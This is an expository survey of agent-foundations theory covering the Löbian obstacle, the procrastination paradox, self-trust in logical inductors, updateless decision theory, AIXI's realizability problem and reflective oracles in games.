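Fallenstein and Soares considered formal proof the best available model of abstract reasoning, though they thought it unlikely that real agents would rely on proofs alone. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had studied agents that do. Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving in Peano arithmetic that the action is safe. It wants to hand over to a successor that follows the same rule, so it tries to reason as follows:

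1. If the successor takes action b, then Peano arithmetic proves "b is safe".
2. If Peano arithmetic proves "b is safe", then b is safe.
3. Therefore, whatever the successor does will be safe.

The agent can get line 1 from the successor's code. Line 2 has the form □P → P, and by Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can prove it only for actions it can already prove safe. The agent would therefore have to prove for itself that each action the successor might take is safe, and the successor's later proofs would add nothing. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

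The obstacle applies only to proofs that the agent hasn't seen. If the successor presented a finished proof, the agent could check it line by line and reach the same conclusion. Amin proposes in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that programs able to modify themselves should have to supply a proof with each modification. But an agent deciding today whether to rely on next year's proofs can't check them yet.

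An early repair gives the first agent a stronger theory, PA+1, which is Peano arithmetic plus the axiom □P → P for every sentence P. An agent that uses PA+1 can prove line 2 for a successor that uses Peano arithmetic, but not for one that uses PA+1, because Löb's theorem applies to the new theory too. That would take PA+2, which adds the same kind of axiom for PA+1, and so on. Each successor's theory would therefore prove less than the one before, even if its computer were faster. An agent that started with PA+1000 and handed over to a new successor every day would be down to Peano arithmetic after 1,000 days.

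*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* disputes that the problem is genuine. The post appeals to a "semantic map", which is an agent's interpretation of its formal language and isn't one of the agent's axioms. A commenter replies that the same proofs work for an agent with such a map, unless the map changes how the agent reasons or acts. The reply seems right, since line 2 is still unprovable.

### The procrastination paradox

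An endless chain of agents, each accepting the next one's proofs, would never run out of theories. Yudkowsky's procrastination paradox shows how such a chain can fail.

Suppose there is a button and a new agent every day, forever. An agent gets 1 unit of utility if it or any later agent presses the button, and 0 otherwise. Each agent presses the button unless it can prove that a later agent will. Today's agent reasons that tomorrow's agent will either press the button or have a proof that someone after it will. Today's agent trusts any such proof, so it concludes that someone will press the button later, and does nothing. Every later agent reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses it.

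The agents' shared belief that someone will press the button is false, but they never run into a contradiction, because on any given day someone could still press it later, so their reasoning is consistent but unsound.

The paradox disappears if the button stops working after day 30. The last agent has no one to leave the task to, so it presses the button, and the earlier agents were right to expect this. The paradox also disappears if the reward shrinks by 1% for each day of delay, because pressing the button today is then worth 1 and leaving it is worth at most 0.99. Commenters on *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* discuss both kinds of limit, and one doubts that agents could keep leaving a task to the next forever in real life. Another replies that we would like every agent in an endless sequence to be able to trust the next, and that this kind of trust makes the agents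 prove something false. A deadline would get the button pressed but would not correct their reasoning.

The post shows that agents can procrastinate without using proofs. Its agents consult a reflective oracle, which gives them probabilities for one another's behaviour. An agent must press the button if the probability of a later press is below 1; otherwise it may press or not. Suppose the probability that someone presses on day 5 or later were below 1. Then the probability for day 6 or later would also be below 1, so the agent on day 5 would certainly press, making the first probability 1, a contradiction. The same argument applies to every day, so all these probabilities must be 1. But then no agent has to press the button, and it is consistent that none ever does.

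*A simple model of the Löbstacle* describes the resulting dilemma. The strongest ways to let an agent trust itself lead to inconsistency, and weaker ones can lead to endless procrastination.

### Trusting later prices

Probabilities offer a way around Löb's theorem. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that the theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* announced Paul Christiano's probabilistic approach, but his method is computationally infeasible and also fails the procrastination paradox.

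Logical inductors are computable, though very slow, and they learn to trust their own later prices. Today's price for a sentence approaches the market's current expectation of its price at a later date. A logical inductor can expect the price of "odd" to move from 50 cents to nearly $1 or nearly $0, but it can't keep expecting such prices to rise on average. If it did, a trader could profit by buying early.

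The self-trust theorem is more specific. Let φ₁, φ₂, … be an efficient list of sentences, let p be a probability, and let f(n) be a day after day n that is reasonably easy to calculate. The quantity Sₙ is 0 if the price of φₙ on day f(n) is p or less, 1 if that price is at least p + δ for some small δ, and rises steadily with the price in between. Let Eₙ be the market's expected value on day n, and count φₙ as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.

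**The self-trust theorem:** for any logical inductor,

Eₙ(φₙ × Sₙ) ≥ p × Eₙ(Sₙ) − εₙ

where the error εₙ approaches 0 as n grows.

If we ignore the error and divide by Eₙ(Sₙ), this becomes roughly:

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p

If the reasoner supposes that it will later assign a sentence a probability above p, it now assigns that sentence a probability of at least about p.

We can see why by imagining a market that lacks this trust. It assigns a 30% chance to the price of "odd" later being above 95 cents but, conditional on that, only a 60% chance to "odd" itself. A share that pays $1 if both are true therefore costs 0.3 × 0.6 = 18 cents. A trader buys one of these shares and sells 0.95 of a share in "the later price is above 95 cents" for 28.5 cents, which leaves it 10.5 cents ahead.

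If the later price is above 95 cents, the trader owes 95 cents on the share it sold. It raises more than this by selling one share of "odd" at the new price, and the share it bought covers whatever it owes on "odd". If the later price isn't above 95 cents, it owes nothing. Either way, it keeps at least 10.5 cents. If the market kept making this mistake with new tickets, the trader could exploit it.

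The guarantee is weak when the market price implies that the supposition is unlikely. If the error is 0.01 and the chance of a later price above 95 cents is only 2%, the theorem guarantees only that the conditional belief is at least (0.95 × 0.02 − 0.01) / 0.02, or 45%.

### Why this trust is not contradictory

For the sentence "1 = 2", the proof-based version of self-trust is "if Peano arithmetic proves 1 = 2, then 1 = 2". This is equivalent to saying that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic can't prove. A logical inductor avoids this problem because it assigns a probability near 0 to the price of "1 = 2" ever rising above 95 cents again, so both sides of the inequality are close to 0. By Löb's theorem, a proof of □P → P yields a proof of P, but a logical inductor can trust the later price of a sentence without having to believe the sentence now.

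Sentences about their own later prices are a harder test. Let Dₙ be the sentence "the price of Dₙ on day f(n) will be below 50 cents". If the reasoner supposes that the later price will be 50 cents or more, it should give Dₙ a probability of 0, because Dₙ is then false. A version of the theorem with a sharp threshold would wrongly require about 50%.

The gradual threshold avoids this. The reasoner learns that the later price will be extremely close to 50 cents. If p is 0.5, Sₙ stays close to 0, so the theorem requires almost nothing. If p is 0.49 and δ is 0.005, Sₙ is 1, and the market assigns Dₙ a probability of 50%, which satisfies the theorem. The reasoner can trust its later prices in general but still disagree with them about a paradoxical sentence when it supposes an exact price.

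Unlike the proof-based agent, a logical inductor can also come to trust theories stronger than its own. For example, if the standard axioms of set theory are consistent, a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic learns to expect that no proof of up to g(n) symbols will derive a contradiction from them, for any computable function g. It also learns to distrust inconsistent theories that a fast program can list, even if the shortest proofs of a contradiction are very long.

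### From later beliefs to later actions

An agent can trust its later beliefs completely and still want to prevent its later self from acting on them. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a problem called counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. After seeing heads, an ordinary expected-utility maximiser refuses, because paying now only loses $10. Its earlier self would have liked to bind it to pay, even though its later beliefs are accurate.

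The self-trust theorem also doesn't help with actions the agent never takes. As with other false suppositions, traders can't correct the market's estimate of what would have followed.

Demski and colleagues look for conditions under which an agent does not want to change its later decisions. They use updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An agent following this theory takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before making its observations, so it pays the $10.

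One version of the theory chooses a response to every possible observation in a single calculation. Demski and colleagues assume that an agent's results depend only on its outward behaviour. A plan that includes self-modification then can't do better than one that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this result unsatisfying because the agent has already planned every later action, so it never has to trust a decision it hasn't predicted.

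In another version, the agent chooses a response to one observation at a time, which leaves later decisions open but can cause coordination failures. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, and its memory of the first press is erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. On the second press, the agent knows which press it is but not what it chose before. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that it chose red, pressing red is worth $4 on average and pressing green only $2, so it presses red, even though pressing green both times would have paid the most.

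Demski and colleagues assume that such failures do not occur, and prove a result in which the agent knows that its later actions will follow from its decision rule but not what they will be. They also restrict each self-modification to changing the response to a single observation. But the proof needs a strong assumption that they call Faith in Joint Argmax. Roughly, the agent must expect at least as good an outcome from its later self taking whichever action scores best as from the best specific action. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing which move it is, and they consider it almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

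Logical induction doesn't yet provide what an updateless agent needs. Such an agent acts on commitments that its early beliefs would have favoured, but a logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything. The agent would also need a plan for each complete set of beliefs it might later have. On any day, a logical inductor prices only finitely many sentences, and a sentence listing all those prices would be far longer than any sentence it has priced. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modification that handles these long sentences, but Demski and colleagues only conjecture that it could be part of a full solution.

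A later note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to weaken the assumption by allowing the agent to undervalue its later choice by some amount. It shows that this error doesn't grow in the rest of the proof. If utilities run from 0 to 1 and the agent's estimate is 0.02 too low, self-modification can look at most 0.02 better than leaving itself unchanged. The note then combines a logical inductor with a boundedly rational inductive agent, which keeps testing options whose promised reward is higher than it expects to get. Under further conditions, the apparent advantage of self-modification approaches 0 on average over many rounds.

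An average that approaches 0 still allows rare exceptions. If the apparent advantage were 1 in rounds 1, 10, 100 and so on, and 0 in all the others, its average over the first million rounds would be only 0.000007. But an agent that can permanently change itself could make a bad change in a single such round.

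## Why can the ideal universal agent not belong to the world it predicts?

Unlike the ticket program, AIXI has no trouble with long computations. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) considers a message encrypted with the product n of two large primes. AIXI has to learn very little to read it, because n already determines the primes and AIXI has unlimited time to compute them. Hutter's theory separates how much an agent has to observe from how much it has to compute, and ignores limits on the second. The resulting agent can learn about any computable world, but it can't be part of one because it needs unlimited computation.

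### Solomonoff induction

AIXI's beliefs are based on Solomonoff induction, which predicts a sequence of bits using the universal semimeasure M. For a string x,

M(x) = the sum of 2⁻ˡ⁽ᵖ⁾ over all programs p whose output begins with x

where l(p) is the length of p in bits. A 10-bit program contributes 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about a millionth. The probability that the next bit after x is 1 is M(x followed by 1) divided by M(x).

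*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) proves that if a K-bit program prints the whole sequence, Solomonoff induction makes at most K mistakes, where a mistake means giving the true next bit a probability of ½ or less. The program contributes 2⁻ᴷ to M, the probability that Solomonoff induction assigns to the sequence so far, so M never falls below 2⁻ᴷ. M starts at no more than 1 and each mistake at least halves it, so there can be at most K mistakes. If a 1,000-bit program prints the digits of π, Solomonoff induction makes at most 1,000 mistakes on them, however long it continues.

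Some sequences involve chance. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that if a computable probability distribution generates the sequence, the predictions converge to the true probabilities.

### AIXI and what is proved about it

AIXI adds actions and rewards. At each step the agent sends an action to the environment and receives an observation and a reward. A hypothesis is now a program p that reads the agent's actions and outputs observations and rewards. A policy f is a rule for choosing an action, given everything that has happened so far. AIXI follows the policy f that maximises

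the sum of 2⁻ˡ⁽ᵖ⁾ × V(f, p) over all programs p that fit the history so far

where V(f, p) is the total reward that f would collect from p between now and some fixed last step.

Suppose only two programs fit the history, one of 10 bits and one of 12, so their weights are in the ratio 4 to 1. Pressing the left button gives a reward of 1 under the shorter program and 0 under the longer one. Pressing the right button gives 0 under the shorter program and 3 under the longer one. The left button scores 4 × 1 = 4 and the right button scores 1 × 3 = 3, so AIXI presses the left one.

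Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI* that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent gets a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights. Another agent may still do better in a particular environment. Demski and Garrabrant consider this optimality fairly trivial, since it is essentially AIXI's definition.

Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that every policy is Pareto optimal in this class of environments, including one that always takes the same action.

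No limit like the one of K mistakes holds for actions, because an agent may be unable to recover from a wrong action the way a predictor can recover from a wrong guess. Hutter shows this with two simple environments. In one, pressing the left button on the first step leads to a reward of 1 on every step, and pressing the right button leads to 0 forever. In the other, the buttons are reversed. Whichever button an agent presses first, it gets no reward in one of the two environments.

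AIXI's behaviour also depends heavily on the programming language that determines the lengths l(p). *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes a choice of language that makes AIXI stick to any given computable policy, however bad, as long as the rewards it expects don't fall too close to zero.

### Why AIXI is outside its own hypotheses

No program can compute Solomonoff induction's predictions. If one could, we could write a contrarian program that computes the prediction for each bit and prints a bit that had a probability of ½ or less. The contrarian has some finite length K, so Solomonoff induction makes at most K mistakes on its output. But it makes a mistake on every bit, so neither the contrarian nor a program that computes the predictions can exist. A program can only approximate M from below, by running more and more programs for longer and longer.

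AIXI uses the same kind of mix and is also uncomputable. Its hypotheses include only environments whose probabilities a program can compute or approximate from below. Meulemans and colleagues point out that an environment containing a second AIXI is not among them. Neither is a world that contains the first AIXI. If AIXI controlled a robot and pointed its camera at the processor running AIXI, the images could depend on calculations that none of its hypotheses can reproduce.

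Realizability is the assumption that an agent's hypotheses include the true environment. It fails for AIXI in any world that has to compute AIXI. Demski and Garrabrant object that the theory can define rational behaviour only for an agent much bigger than the world it learns about. They stress that their concern isn't whether real physics is computable.

### A time limit does not remove the mismatch

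Hutter designed a computable version called AIXItl, which considers only programs that are at most l bits long and run for at most t steps per action. Each candidate program proposes an action and estimates the reward it can expect. AIXItl first searches all proofs up to a certain length and keeps the candidates that provably never overestimate. Before each action, it runs them all and takes the action with the highest estimate.

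Hutter proves that AIXItl's estimates are always at least as high as those of any candidate that passes this test. The time per action is about 2ˡ × t. With l = 100 and one second per candidate, running all the candidates in turn would take about three trillion times the age of the universe. The initial proof search usually takes even longer.

AIXItl's own code can be short enough to meet the length limit, but it is far too slow to meet the time limit. If its world contained a second AIXItl, no candidate could predict the copy by running it, because the copy needs about 2ˡ × t steps and the candidate has only t. Raising t doesn't help, because the copy's running time grows by the same factor. A candidate might still use a shortcut, but none is guaranteed to exist.

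The proof requirement causes a separate problem. Hutter notes that a program may produce good actions quickly but take unreasonably long to justify them. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes a prior under which AIXItl never acts.

### What survives without realizability

Whatever the world is like, a mix of hypotheses can predict only so much worse than any hypothesis in it. Suppose the mix gives a hypothesis a prior weight of 1/1,024. If that hypothesis gives the observed data a probability of P, the mix gives the data at least P/1,024. A standard measure of prediction loss is how many times 1 must be halved to reach the probability given to the data. The mix's loss is therefore at most 10 greater than the hypothesis's, even if the hypothesis is false. For this reason, Demski and Garrabrant deny that AIXI has to assume a computable world. Even in an uncomputable world,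 its total loss exceeds any computable predictor's by no more than a constant that depends on the predictor's prior weight.

A reasoner whose hypotheses are all false may also never settle on one. Suppose the reasoner considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads 70% of the time or 30% of the time, and the coin is actually fair. Each head multiplies the odds on "70%" by 7/3, and each tail divides them by the same amount. Ten more heads than tails will turn even odds into about 4,800 to 1. A fair coin keeps producing leads of this size in both directions, so the reasoner will forever swing between near-certainty in one hypothesis and near-certainty in the other.

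The reasoner is also badly calibrated, because when it gives heads a 70% chance, the coin lands heads only half the time. But if the two hypotheses started with equal weight, its total log loss is never more than one bit higher than that of the better hypothesis. Demski and Garrabrant add that estimates of averages, hidden quantities and causal structure can fail.

They know of no optimality result for AIXI's actions that doesn't assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is among the hypotheses. A modified AIXI that takes somewhat randomised actions approaches optimal behaviour over time, but the proof also makes this assumption. Whether AIXI does well without it is unknown.

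### Joint AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct way to bring AIXI's actions inside its model. Ordinary AIXI's hypotheses take actions as inputs rather than predicting them. Joint AIXI applies Solomonoff's mix to the whole history, so each program must predict both the actions and the percepts (the observations and rewards that follow them). To evaluate an action, joint AIXI adds it to the history and predicts the next percept. Programs that predicted the action gain weight, so the agent's own choice counts as evidence about its world.

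Joint AIXI is uncomputable, so its hypotheses don't include the process that generates its actions. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions.

In one test environment, each percept copies the last action. A history might read 00 11 11 00 11, with every second bit matching the one before. In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011), Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane remark that any child would quickly learn this pattern, but prove that Solomonoff induction can fail to. On some sequences of this kind, the probability it assigns to the copied bit does not converge to 1. These sequences can't be computable, so the limit of K mistakes doesn't apply to them.

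So for some sequences of actions, the total probability that joint AIXI gives to the correct percepts falls to 0. Ordinary AIXI can't fail this way, because the copying environment is one of its hypotheses. If that hypothesis had a weight of 1/100, the total probability could never fall below 1/100, whatever the actions were.

Normalising M repairs this failure. M leaves some probability for programs that stop printing, and normalising removes it by dividing the probabilities of 0 and 1 by their total, so 0.6 and 0.1 become about 0.86 and 0.14. Wyeth and Hutter show that the normalised mix learns every deterministic environment, even when an adversary chooses the actions. The original M's error in the copying environment is therefore that it keeps assigning probability to the history ending, not that it comes to predict the wrong percept.

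Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the repair extends to environments that involve chance, but they leave the question open. They also have no result on how fast the normalised version learns. The original version might do well when it chooses its own actions, since joint AIXI may never choose the actions an adversary would. They consider reflective AIXI a neater solution. It uses a reflective oracle to include agents like itself among its hypotheses.

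### An agent made of bits on a tape

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went much further in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), which proposes several degrees of embeddedness. In the most extreme, the universe is a computing machine and the agent is just a collection of bits on its tape. The agent has no protected inputs or outputs, and the machine can overwrite any part of it.

Wyeth and Hutter accept that this model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. Demski and Garrabrant object that Orseau and Ring measure an agent's intelligence from the position of a superintelligent designer who stands outside the universe and chooses which agent to place in it. An embedded agent cannot take that position when it considers how it should think. The two criticisms are compatible, because the model describes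 an embedded agent's situation accurately but gives little guidance on how such an agent should reason.

### Models that describe only part of the world

The copying environment suggests another approach, which is to state the rule for the percepts and leave the actions unspecified. Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian research develops incomplete hypotheses of this kind. Such a hypothesis permits a set of probability distributions, and the agent makes no assumption about which is correct. A small agent can then have a true hypothesis about a world it couldn't describe in full.

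The agent evaluates each option by the lowest expected reward consistent with its hypothesis. If the hypothesis doesn't constrain the output of the ticket's program, the ticket could be worth $0, so the agent takes the $40. If the hypothesis implies at least a 45% probability that the output is odd, the ticket is worth at least $45 on average, so the agent takes the ticket.

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) studies how quickly a program can learn such a hypothesis. In each of T rounds, the learner picks an option, an adversary picks any distribution that the true hypothesis permits for that option, and the learner sees the outcome. Let V be the best worst-case reward per round available to someone who knows the true hypothesis but not the adversary's choices. The learner's regret is T × V minus its expected total reward.

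They consider hypotheses in which unknown linear equations connect the chosen option to the average outcome. Their simpler learner keeps a set of outcomes it considers possible, and picks the option whose worst case within that set looks best. It repeats this option for a block of rounds and averages the outcomes. If the average lies outside the set, the learner enlarges the set to include it. The learner may never discover everything the true hypothesis permits, but this does no harm because it misses only possibilities the adversary hasn't used.

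This learner's regret grows roughly as T to the power ⅔, and a better learner's grows roughly as √T. Over a million rounds, ignoring constant factors, the regret would be 10,000 for the first and 1,000 for the second. The better learner runs in polynomial time, but Kosoy and Pathak also show that several small generalisations of the problem are NP-hard, so none has a polynomial-time method unless P equals NP.

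This approach weakens realizability without removing it, since the true incomplete hypothesis must still be on the learner's list. The guarantee can also be weak, because if the hypothesis permits almost anything, V is low and the learner can meet the standard while receiving very little reward. In these games a bad choice affects only one round, so the results don't cover worlds where the first button press determines everything that follows.

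### Planning with an approximate predictor

A real agent could try to approximate the ideal mix, for example by training a model on many environments. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, asks how the errors of such a model affect an agent that uses it to plan. Let η be the model's average excess loss compared with the ideal mix, in bits, on data collected by some training policy. Suppose the agent then follows a different policy, in an environment whose shortest program has K bits. Its total squared prediction error is at most of the order of

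K + κ × η × 2ᴷ

where κ is the largest factor by which the new policy makes any situation more common than it was in training.

With K = 20, η = 0.001 and κ = 1, the formula gives about 1,070. Raising κ to 100 gives about 105,000. For a perfect copy of the mix, η would be 0 and the formula would give 20. The penalty is so large because a model can be very wrong in a rare case and still have a small average error. An environment with a 20-bit program has a weight of about a millionth, so even a large error there barely changes the average. The same can be true of errors about rarely tried actions.

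Suwandi proves that the penalty is this large for infinitely many computable environments, given enough steps. But the two kinds of rarity don't always multiply. The factor 2ᴷ disappears from the penalty if nothing the agent sees before it predicts distinguishes the environment from the others.

Planning makes matters worse because it favours options whose value the model overestimates. In one of Suwandi's examples, an agent chooses 20 binary actions in a row. Twenty 0s give a reward of 1 with probability ¼, and every other sequence does so with probability ½. The model is right about the other sequences but assigns twenty 0s a probability of ¾, so the planner picks them. A training policy that acts at random tries this sequence only about once in a million attempts, so the model's average excess loss is less than a millionth of a bit.

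For rewards between 0 and 1, Suwandi also proves a bound that holds even if the policy leads to some unfamiliar situations. The model's error about a policy's value is at most the probability of entering a situation that is more than c times as common under the policy as in training, plus √(0.35 × c × η). If that probability is 1%, c is 100 and η is 0.0001, the error is at most about 0.07.

These guarantees hold only over a limited number of steps. For any computable predictor, a contrarian program can print a sequence in which the predictor never gives the next bit a probability above ⅝. The ideal mix gives the whole sequence some fixed positive probability, so the predictor's excess loss grows without limit with the number of steps. Suwandi's results also require the true environment to have a positive weight in the mix, and they keep the agent's policy separate from its model of the environment.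 They therefore don't apply to an agent that must predict its own actions.

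## How can agents model others as powerful as themselves?

AIXI's hypotheses don't include a world with a second AIXI in it, so the theory doesn't cover what happens when two such agents meet. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) illustrates the difficulty with Matching Pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins a dollar if they differ.

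Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each has the other's source code. If each runs the other to find out what it will choose, neither ever finishes. No other method of prediction would let both players predict correctly and respond well, because whatever the two choices are, one player has lost and could have won by switching. For example, if the first player chooses heads and the second predicts this, the second chooses tails. But if the first predicts that, it chooses tails too.

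A halting oracle is an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any ordinary program stops. A player with one can predict ordinary programs, but it can't in general predict an opponent that also has one.

### The grain of truth problem

Game theorists usually avoid the regress by assuming that the players are at a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. In Matching Pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to toss a fair coin. The assumption doesn't explain how the players would come to behave that way.

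In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a known game forever, see each other's moves and update their beliefs about each other's strategies by Bayes' rule. They showed that if each player always makes a best response to its current beliefs, and initially gave the others' actual strategies some positive probability, their play eventually comes arbitrarily close to that of a Nash equilibrium.

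The requirement of positive probability is called a grain of truth. It is hard to meet because each player's actual strategy is a best response to beliefs about the other players' strategies. The class of strategies the players consider must therefore contain the best responses to beliefs about that class. Finding a reasonably large class of this kind is the grain of truth problem.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example based on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $4 and the other gets nothing. The class contains every strategy that cooperates until some fixed round or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. It also contains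 the strategy with no fixed round, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. If a player expects the other to start defecting in round 10, its best response is to start in round 9, and that strategy is also in the class. But if we add tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, some best responses fall outside the class.

Larger classes have problems too. If the class contains all computable strategies, the best response to a broad mix of them is usually uncomputable, as it is for AIXI. If it contains all strategies, there are too many for a prior to give each one a positive probability.

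### Oracles that answer questions about their own users

Fallenstein and colleagues solve this with a device that can answer questions about programs that use the device. A program queries the device with another program M and a fraction p to find out whether M outputs 1 with probability above p. M may toss coins and consult the device too.

**Reflective oracle:** an oracle is reflective if, for every program M that is certain to stop and output 0 or 1, and every fraction p from 0 to 1,

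- it answers "yes" if M outputs 1 with a probability greater than p;
- it answers "no" if M outputs 1 with a probability less than p;
- it may answer either way, at random if necessary, if the probability is exactly p.

A diagonal argument seems to rule this out. Let L be a program that obtains its own code and asks the oracle whether L outputs 1 with probability above ½. L outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no".

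Let q be the probability that the oracle answers "yes". Then L outputs 1 with probability 1 − q, and there are three cases:

1. If 1 − q is greater than ½, the oracle must always answer "yes". Then q is 1, so 1 − q is 0, which is a contradiction.
2. If 1 − q is less than ½, the oracle must always answer "no". Then q is 0, so 1 − q is 1, which is also a contradiction.
3. If 1 − q is exactly ½, the oracle may answer as it likes, and q = ½ is consistent.

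So every reflective oracle has to answer this question with a fair coin toss. If L used a threshold of 0.3 instead, the oracle would have to answer "yes" 70% of the time, so that L outputs 1 with probability 0.3. The price of a self-referential sentence in a logical inductor ends up close to its threshold for a similar reason. A program can estimate its own output probability as closely as it likes by trying many values of p. But it can't use the oracle to confirm the exact value, and it would need to do that to contradict the oracle.

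### Why such an oracle exists

A single troublesome program is easy to handle, but the oracle must answer consistently about infinitely many programs that consult it about one another. Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that it can, as Garrabrant and colleagues did for market prices.

The proof starts with any guess at the probability of a "yes" to each question and the probability that each program outputs 1. It then defines which revisions of the guess are allowed. If the guessed probability for M is above p, the revised answer to the question about M and p must be "yes", and if it is below p, the revised answer must be "no". If it equals p, any probability of "yes" is allowed. The revised probability for a program depends on its first step. If the program tosses a fair coin, for example, its revised probability is the average of the guessed probabilities for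 the two programs it could continue as. If it consults the oracle, the average is weighted by the guessed probability of each answer.

A guess gives a reflective oracle if it is one of its own allowed revisions. Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply directly, because a guess can have many allowed revisions. Kakutani's theorem covers rules that send each point to a set of points, provided that the set is convex and changes in a suitably continuous way. Fallenstein and colleagues use an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem.

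For L, the revised probability of "yes" is 1 if q is below ½, 0 if q is above ½, and anything from 0 to 1 if q is exactly ½. Only ½ can be revised to itself. If the oracle had to give a definite answer when q is ½, no value of q could be revised to itself.

### From oracle questions to Nash equilibria

An agent can use a reflective oracle to choose between two actions without simulating an endless regress. Let u₀ and u₁ be the expected utilities of actions 0 and 1, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent writes a program E that simulates the world once with each action and then tosses a biased coin, so that E outputs 1 with probability

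(u₁ − u₀ + 1) / 2

The agent submits E to the oracle with p = ½, then takes action 1 if the answer is "yes" and action 0 if it is "no". If u₁ is 0.8 and u₀ is 0.6, E outputs 1 with probability 0.6, so the answer is "yes". If the world contains another agent of this kind, E has to simulate that agent too. The simulation finishes because that agent only consults the oracle once and then acts.

In Matching Pennies, let action 1 be heads, and let h₁ and h₂ be the probabilities that the first and second players choose heads. Heads is worth h₂ to the first player and tails is worth 1 − h₂, so that player's program E outputs 1 with probability h₂. If h₂ were above ½, the first player would always choose heads, so the second would always choose tails and h₂ would be 0. If h₂ were below ½, the same argument would make it 1. So h₂ must be ½, and likewise h₁, with the oracle supplying the randomness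 in both players' choices.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that, in general, the agents' probabilities form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle satisfies the definition for the questions the agents submit. In ordinary game theory, a game's description has to list the players, but here a player is part of the world that the program E simulates.

They also prove that if a game's payoffs are rational numbers, every Nash equilibrium of the game comes from some reflective oracle. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road and are safe if both keep left or both keep right. One reflective oracle makes both drivers keep left, and another makes both keep right. The drivers coordinate without communicating or learning anything, because they consult the same oracle.

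### Reflective AIXI

Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Taylor used these oracles in 2015 to define a version of AIXI that can be part of the worlds it predicts. Its hypotheses are all the environments that a program with access to a fixed reflective oracle can simulate. Some of these programs might run forever without producing an output, so an extended definition lets the oracle treat such a program as if it output 0, 1 or a random mixture of the two.

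Leike and colleagues prove that a program with access to the oracle can compute both the weighted mix of all these hypotheses and a policy that is optimal for that mix. The policy uses the oracle to compare actions and chooses at random if they are tied. A program with the oracle can therefore also simulate an environment that contains other reflective AIXIs, so that environment has a positive weight in the mix. This solves the grain of truth problem for a class that includes every computable strategy.

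No program can compute a reflective oracle. If one could, you could write a second program that computes the oracle's answer about what the second program will output, then outputs the opposite. The second program would use no randomness, so the oracle couldn't avoid the contradiction by randomizing its answer.

But Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce estimates that settle on the right answers. At stage k, their method considers only the first k questions and rounds the probability of each answer to a multiple of 1/2ᵏ. It runs each program in those questions for at most k steps and rejects any set of answers that the outputs so far contradict. It then extends a surviving set to the next stage, and if no extension survives, it goes back to an earlier stage and tries another set. Each stage has only finitely many possible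 sets, so the method can run out of extensions only finitely often at any stage, and the answers eventually settle.

Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness, mainly because of this result. The result provides a program that can be stopped at any time and will have the right answer if it has run long enough. No one has proved an equally good result for ordinary AIXI.

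### Games with unknown rules

A grain of truth guarantees that an agent learns to predict what happens while it follows its own policy, but the agent may still miss the best policy because it may never try the alternatives.

Leike and colleagues show this with two reflective agents that play Matching Pennies without knowing the rules. The first endlessly repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always chooses heads. The first agent wins two-thirds of the rounds, although it could win every round by always choosing heads. The second wins one-third, although it could win every round by playing the opposite of the first agent's pattern. Neither changes, because each has a prior that makes it nearly certain that any deviation will lead to a reward of 0 forever, and it never finds out that this is false because it never deviates.

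One solution is Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then draws again. This makes it explore enough to correct a prior like the ones above. Leike and colleagues prove that if all the agents in a computable game use Thompson sampling, the probability that each agent's policy is within any chosen margin of the best response approaches 1. The game can be one long interaction that never repeats.

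This result has an important limit, because the margin compares an agent's expected reward only with the best it could still get from its current situation. An agent that explores its way into a permanent trap counts as behaving optimally from then on, because it can no longer do better.

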